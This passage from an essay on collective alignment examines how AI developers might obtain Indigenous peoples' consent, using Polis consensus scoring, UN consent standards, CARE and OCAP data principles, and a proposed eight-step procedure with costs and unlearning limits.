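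Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It acknowledges as a limitation that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants were supplying evidence, since the reviewers could overrule them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

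An average of 80 percent agreement shows almost nothing about a small group. If ten of 1,000 participants disagreed with the Model Spec every time, they would lower the average by less than one point. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

### Why ten people in a thousand may not count as a group

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of rule by the majority. The researchers had tried to avoid this by using a score that depends on agreement in every opinion group. For each statement, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

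consensus score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

If 95 percent of one group and 20 percent of another support a statement, it scores only 0.19, however large the first group is. Huang and colleagues found two opinion groups among their participants. The cut-off for the final list was 0.723, which a statement could reach if about 85 percent of each group agreed with it.

The protection works only for groups that the software recognises. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it finds them:

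1. It records each vote as +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement or 0 for a pass. Where someone has not voted on a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote of those who have.
2. It reduces this table to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the variation between people as possible.
3. It divides people into two to five groups according to how close together they are on the map.

Ten people with a distinctive outlook have little effect on such a map. A statement that splits people evenly has a variance of 1, while one that splits them 990 to 10 has a variance of about 0.04. The same ten people would have to dissent on about 25 statements to produce as much variation as one even split.

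Missing votes make this worse. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast about 38 votes each, and 275 statements remained after moderation. If the votes were spread evenly over those statements, only one or two of any ten people would have voted on each. The software would fill in the others' votes with an average drawn almost entirely from the majority.

Suppose that all 1,000 people do vote on the statement "The AI should describe rivers as natural resources", and only the ten disagree. If the software has found groups of 600 and 400 and put the ten in the smaller one, the statement scores 0.97 and easily makes the list. If it had recognised the ten as a third group, the score would be 0.08. (Polis adjusts its estimates slightly so that they never reach exactly 0 or 1.)

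The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, describes its grouping method as "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", but also as predictable and easy to interpret. Organisers could work around the limit by naming the river's people as a group in advance. But naming many peoples would make it very hard for any statement to pass, because a statement with 95 percent agreement in each of 20 groups scores only 0.36. A people mainly needs control over the few matters that are its own, and international standards on consent come closer to providing that.

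### Free, prior and informed consent

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is the main source of the standard of free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision and with time to discuss it, and "informed" means with a full account of the plan and its risks. Three of its articles apply to different parts of the river case.

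- Article 19 concerns laws and administrative measures that may affect a people. If the planning office decided to have an AI assistant summarise submissions about the dam, that might be such a measure.
- Article 31 recognises a people's right to maintain, control, protect and develop its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. This would include the account of the river as an ancestor.
- Article 32 concerns projects that affect a people's lands and resources, and it specifically mentions water. It would apply to the dam itself.

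A people could therefore agree to help with the assistant and still refuse the dam. The dam company could not treat their agreement to help as evidence that they had agreed to the dam.

Consultation and consent differ most when people refuse. A developer that has promised only to consult can listen, explain its reasons and go ahead, but one that has promised to seek consent has to stop. The Declaration's wording leaves some doubt about which it requires. Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult Indigenous peoples, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain" their consent. On a weak reading, a state that has honestly tried to obtain consent and failed may proceed. Article 10, by contrast, plainly prohibits relocation without consent. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, took a middle position. He denied that peoples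 have a general veto, but held that the need for their agreement grows with the seriousness of the effect on them.

The Declaration addresses states and is not a treaty. Some countries have given it more force domestically, including Canada, where a 2021 Act commits the federal government to bringing its laws into line with the Declaration. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but these principles are not legally binding on their own either. Unless national law requires it, a developer that seeks a people's consent to use their knowledge does so voluntarily. States often fall short of the standard as well. Charlton quotes Aluki Kotierk, chair of the 24th UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, who said that Indigenous peoples "remain excluded from decisions" about the foundations of their identity and survival.

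The developer of an existing model can no longer get prior consent for the text the model learned from, but can still ask about future uses. Consent to one use doesn't cover every later use, as a dispute in Arizona showed. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. A developer could cause a similar dispute by collecting a community's judgments to make an assistant more respectful and then using them in a product for a dam company.

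### CARE, OCAP and a Māori licence

The Australian lawyer Terri Janke describes Indigenous data sovereignty as control over how Indigenous data is created, stored, shared and used, according to Swinburne University's *Harnessing artificial intelligence to empower Indigenous peoples and cultures* (2024). Her True Tracks framework has ten principles, including secrecy, attribution and benefit sharing as well as consent.

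The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An open preference dataset that included the river's origin account could meet all the FAIR principles and still violate CARE, because anyone could reuse the account and the people could not stop them.

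OCAP is older and more specific. First Nations in Canada developed it from 1998, and the letters stand for ownership, control, access and possession. Applied to the river people's judgments of an assistant's answers, it would mean the following:

- Ownership: the people own the combined record collectively, much as a person owns information about herself.
- Control: they decide who may collect the judgments and what anyone may use them for, including training.
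- Access: they can see the record wherever it is, and they manage other people's access to it.
- Possession: they physically hold the data, for example on their own server.

Possession makes ownership, control and access easier to enforce, because someone with the only copy of the data can refuse a request without going to court. These collective claims also fill a gap in most privacy law, which protects individuals. An annotator may be able to have her own answers deleted, but her people usually have no equivalent right over a table that summarises everyone's answers.

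In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days so that Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, could build speech recognition. Te Hiku then wrote the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) Licence, under which it looks after the data instead of owning it. The licence allows use only by organisations that respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass benefits back to Māori.

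A licence does not cover recordings that a company finds elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio, including more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that it did not know where those recordings came from or whether anyone had the right to use them. Data sovereignty therefore gives a people the most control over material that is not yet public.

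### Community-approved sources and local systems

The Wororra are an Aboriginal people of the Kimberley, in north-western Australia. Their language is oral, so they keep their law, history and kinship in memory, song, art and ceremony. Outsiders recorded much of this in the twentieth century, and the recordings and notebooks are now in institutions thousands of kilometres away. In *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026) describe their efforts to return some of this material. Vaughan is a researcher, and Woolagoodja is a Traditional Owner whose grandfather Sam worked with several of those outsiders.

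Vaughan and Woolagoodja used Claude to decipher handwriting in a missionary linguist's notebooks, compare genealogies and organise hundreds of scanned documents. They say it did in hours what normally takes months. The genealogies matter politically because they determine who speaks for Country. Vaughan and Woolagoodja then told the model to answer only from published research, verified archives and records that the community had approved. They are now developing a closed system that the community would govern, particularly for younger people who live in town.

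The results look promising for historical research, but Vaughan and Woolagoodja do not give an error rate, and the community-governed system is still a concept. Approving the sources also gives a community only partial control, because it doesn't determine how the model interprets them. The work runs on Claude, which Anthropic controls.

Running a system locally would give a community more control over its data. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports on a two-day gathering in July 2026 at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. Participants in a seven-week course for Indigenous people presented systems that would run inside the communities they serve, with no data leaving the network. One of these, Portage, is meant to help schoolteachers and draws on cultural knowledge. Ali Lang, one of its creators, said that it was built on a layer for governing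 data, and that the essential problem in AI was whether data had come with a community's knowledge and consent.

Krystal Tsosie, a Diné geneticist, said that companies use Indigenous communities' health data to develop treatments that those communities often cannot get or afford. She wants communities to set the research questions and keep samples and data on their ancestral lands, which would give them much more control than approving a finished product.

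Another project, Landlens, would use public data to analyse the cumulative effects of land developments. The river's people might find this more useful than a commercial assistant that describes their beliefs politely, because it could help them argue against the dam with their own evidence. But these were pitches from a short course, and nobody yet knows how well the systems will work in daily use. A model small enough to run on a local server would probably write a weaker submission than a large commercial model would.

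### A procedure for the river

Suppose the developer wants its assistant to handle requests about the river well and will let the river's people make some of the decisions. A defensible procedure would have eight steps.

1. The developer asks whether the people want to take part before it collects anything. It shows them what the assistant already says about the river, explains who would profit and what nobody could undo later, and pays for an adviser of their choice.
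2. The people say who is authorised to decide. A council might sign the agreement, while particular elders decide anything that concerns the river. The developer also needs a safe way to hear from members who disagree with them.
3. Both sides define the categories together. The people might reject "cultural attachment" as a label for what they believe, or refuse to compare pairs of answers and write instructions instead.
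4. Anyone can refuse a question, a subject or the whole project without giving a reason. The developer commits itself beforehand to what each refusal will do, for instance that the assistant will not retell a certain story.
5. The developer records dissent, neutral answers and refusals separately, and reports them together with the majority's view.
6. The two sides agree in writing on how the people can withdraw, what the developer will then delete and what it cannot delete.
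7. Members test the assistant before release. They can block any feature that uses their knowledge or speaks in their name.
8. The agreement ends on a fixed date unless the people renew it. The developer also has to come back earlier if it changes the underlying model or finds a new use for the material.

The fifth step matters because a summary can easily hide indecision. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports an evaluation of the Montréal image generator that learned from community comparisons. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the new model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A developer could truthfully advertise that 70 percent of the judgments expressing a preference favoured the new model, although only a third of all judgments did. Mushkani argues that cities should treat the neutral answers as a signal that needs a decision, and periodically audit and recommission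 such systems.

Under an agreement like this, the assistant could still help an employee of the dam company argue for the dam, but it could not invent a statement of support from the river's people.

### Cost and token participation

The UN often puts the number of Indigenous cultures at about 5,000. If a developer met twelve people from each for three hours, the meetings would take 180,000 hours of participants' time, or about 100 years of full-time work. Paying them $50 an hour would cost $9 million, and interpreters, travel and advisers could easily cost several times as much. A large AI company could pay this, but a small one or a university probably could not.

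The burden on the communities may be harder to reduce. Each round takes a people's twelve participants 36 hours in total. If ten developers each came twice a year, that would be 720 hours a year, and much of the work might fall on the same few elders. A people could limit this by publishing one set of terms for all developers. Some communities already do something similar for archives, using labels from the organisation Local Contexts. These can show, for example, that only women should see a record, or that it belongs to a certain season.

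Three hours is also far too short for most of the procedure. It may be enough to explain the project, ask whether people are interested and find out who could decide. If the whole procedure took ten times as long, the total would be 1.8 million hours. No developer could begin everywhere at once, so it would make sense to start with peoples who ask for an agreement and those whose knowledge the developer already uses. Until the developer reached the others, its assistant could at least avoid speaking in their name.

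A developer might go through all eight steps for appearance's sake. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder, and classed consultation as tokenism when participants had no assurance of influence. Mushkani likewise warns that participation is token when developers consult communities after the main decisions are final. If a community's refusal would not have changed the assistant's features or launch date, the developer was not seeking consent.

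The developer should pay participants the same amount even if they refuse after the first meeting, because paying them only when the project goes ahead means paying for agreement. It should also publish each request participants made and what it did in response, leaving out anything confidential, so that outsiders can see whether participants changed anything important.

### Leaving after training

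The right to withdraw data means little if the developer can't remove what the model learned from it. Training spreads the effect of a people's judgments across the model's parameters, mixed with the effects of all the other data. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without those judgments, which can be extremely expensive.

In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to remove a person's data with less retraining. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, a removal means retraining only one model, which is about a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from less data, which can make it less accurate, and developers do not usually build large assistants this way.

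Other methods adjust the finished model to suppress what it should forget. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these and found that models required to stay useful for other tasks retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers compressed the models by storing each number in 4 bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent. A developer that promised to delete a restricted story could therefore wrongly believe it had done so.

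The people's material is easier to withdraw if the developer keeps it separate from the beginning. If the assistant consults approved documents when it answers, as in the Wororra work, the developer can delete the documents. If the material has shaped only a small add-on, the developer can delete the add-on. Deletion doesn't recover answers that users have already saved, or copies in other companies' training data. The developer should state this in the terms of withdrawal before anyone agrees to take part. The only reliable way to protect the most sensitive stories is not to give them to the developer.

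Regulators can also force a developer to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading those users. An agreement could include a similar penalty for a serious breach, though a developer would be much more willing to risk an add-on than its main model.

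### Staying out

A people may refuse to take part at all. The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, which shows that a refusal can be a lasting policy as well as a negotiating position. But refusing to work with an AI company does not keep a people out of its models, because the company will already have trained them on what outsiders have written. Having to choose between helping to correct a description they never agreed to and leaving it as it is puts pressure on the people to take part, even if the developer is polite.

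The developer can reduce that pressure by how it treats a people that refuses. The assistant could give basic public information about the people, name the source and direct users to whatever the people have published themselves. It should not imitate their voice or use simulated members to replace the missing data. Members who want to use the assistant should get the same quality of help as anyone else, because the choice is not free if refusing means losing services.

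The developer may ask again if something important has changed, unless the people have told it not to. Without these limits, ten developers that each send a reminder every year could wear down a small council that has already answered.
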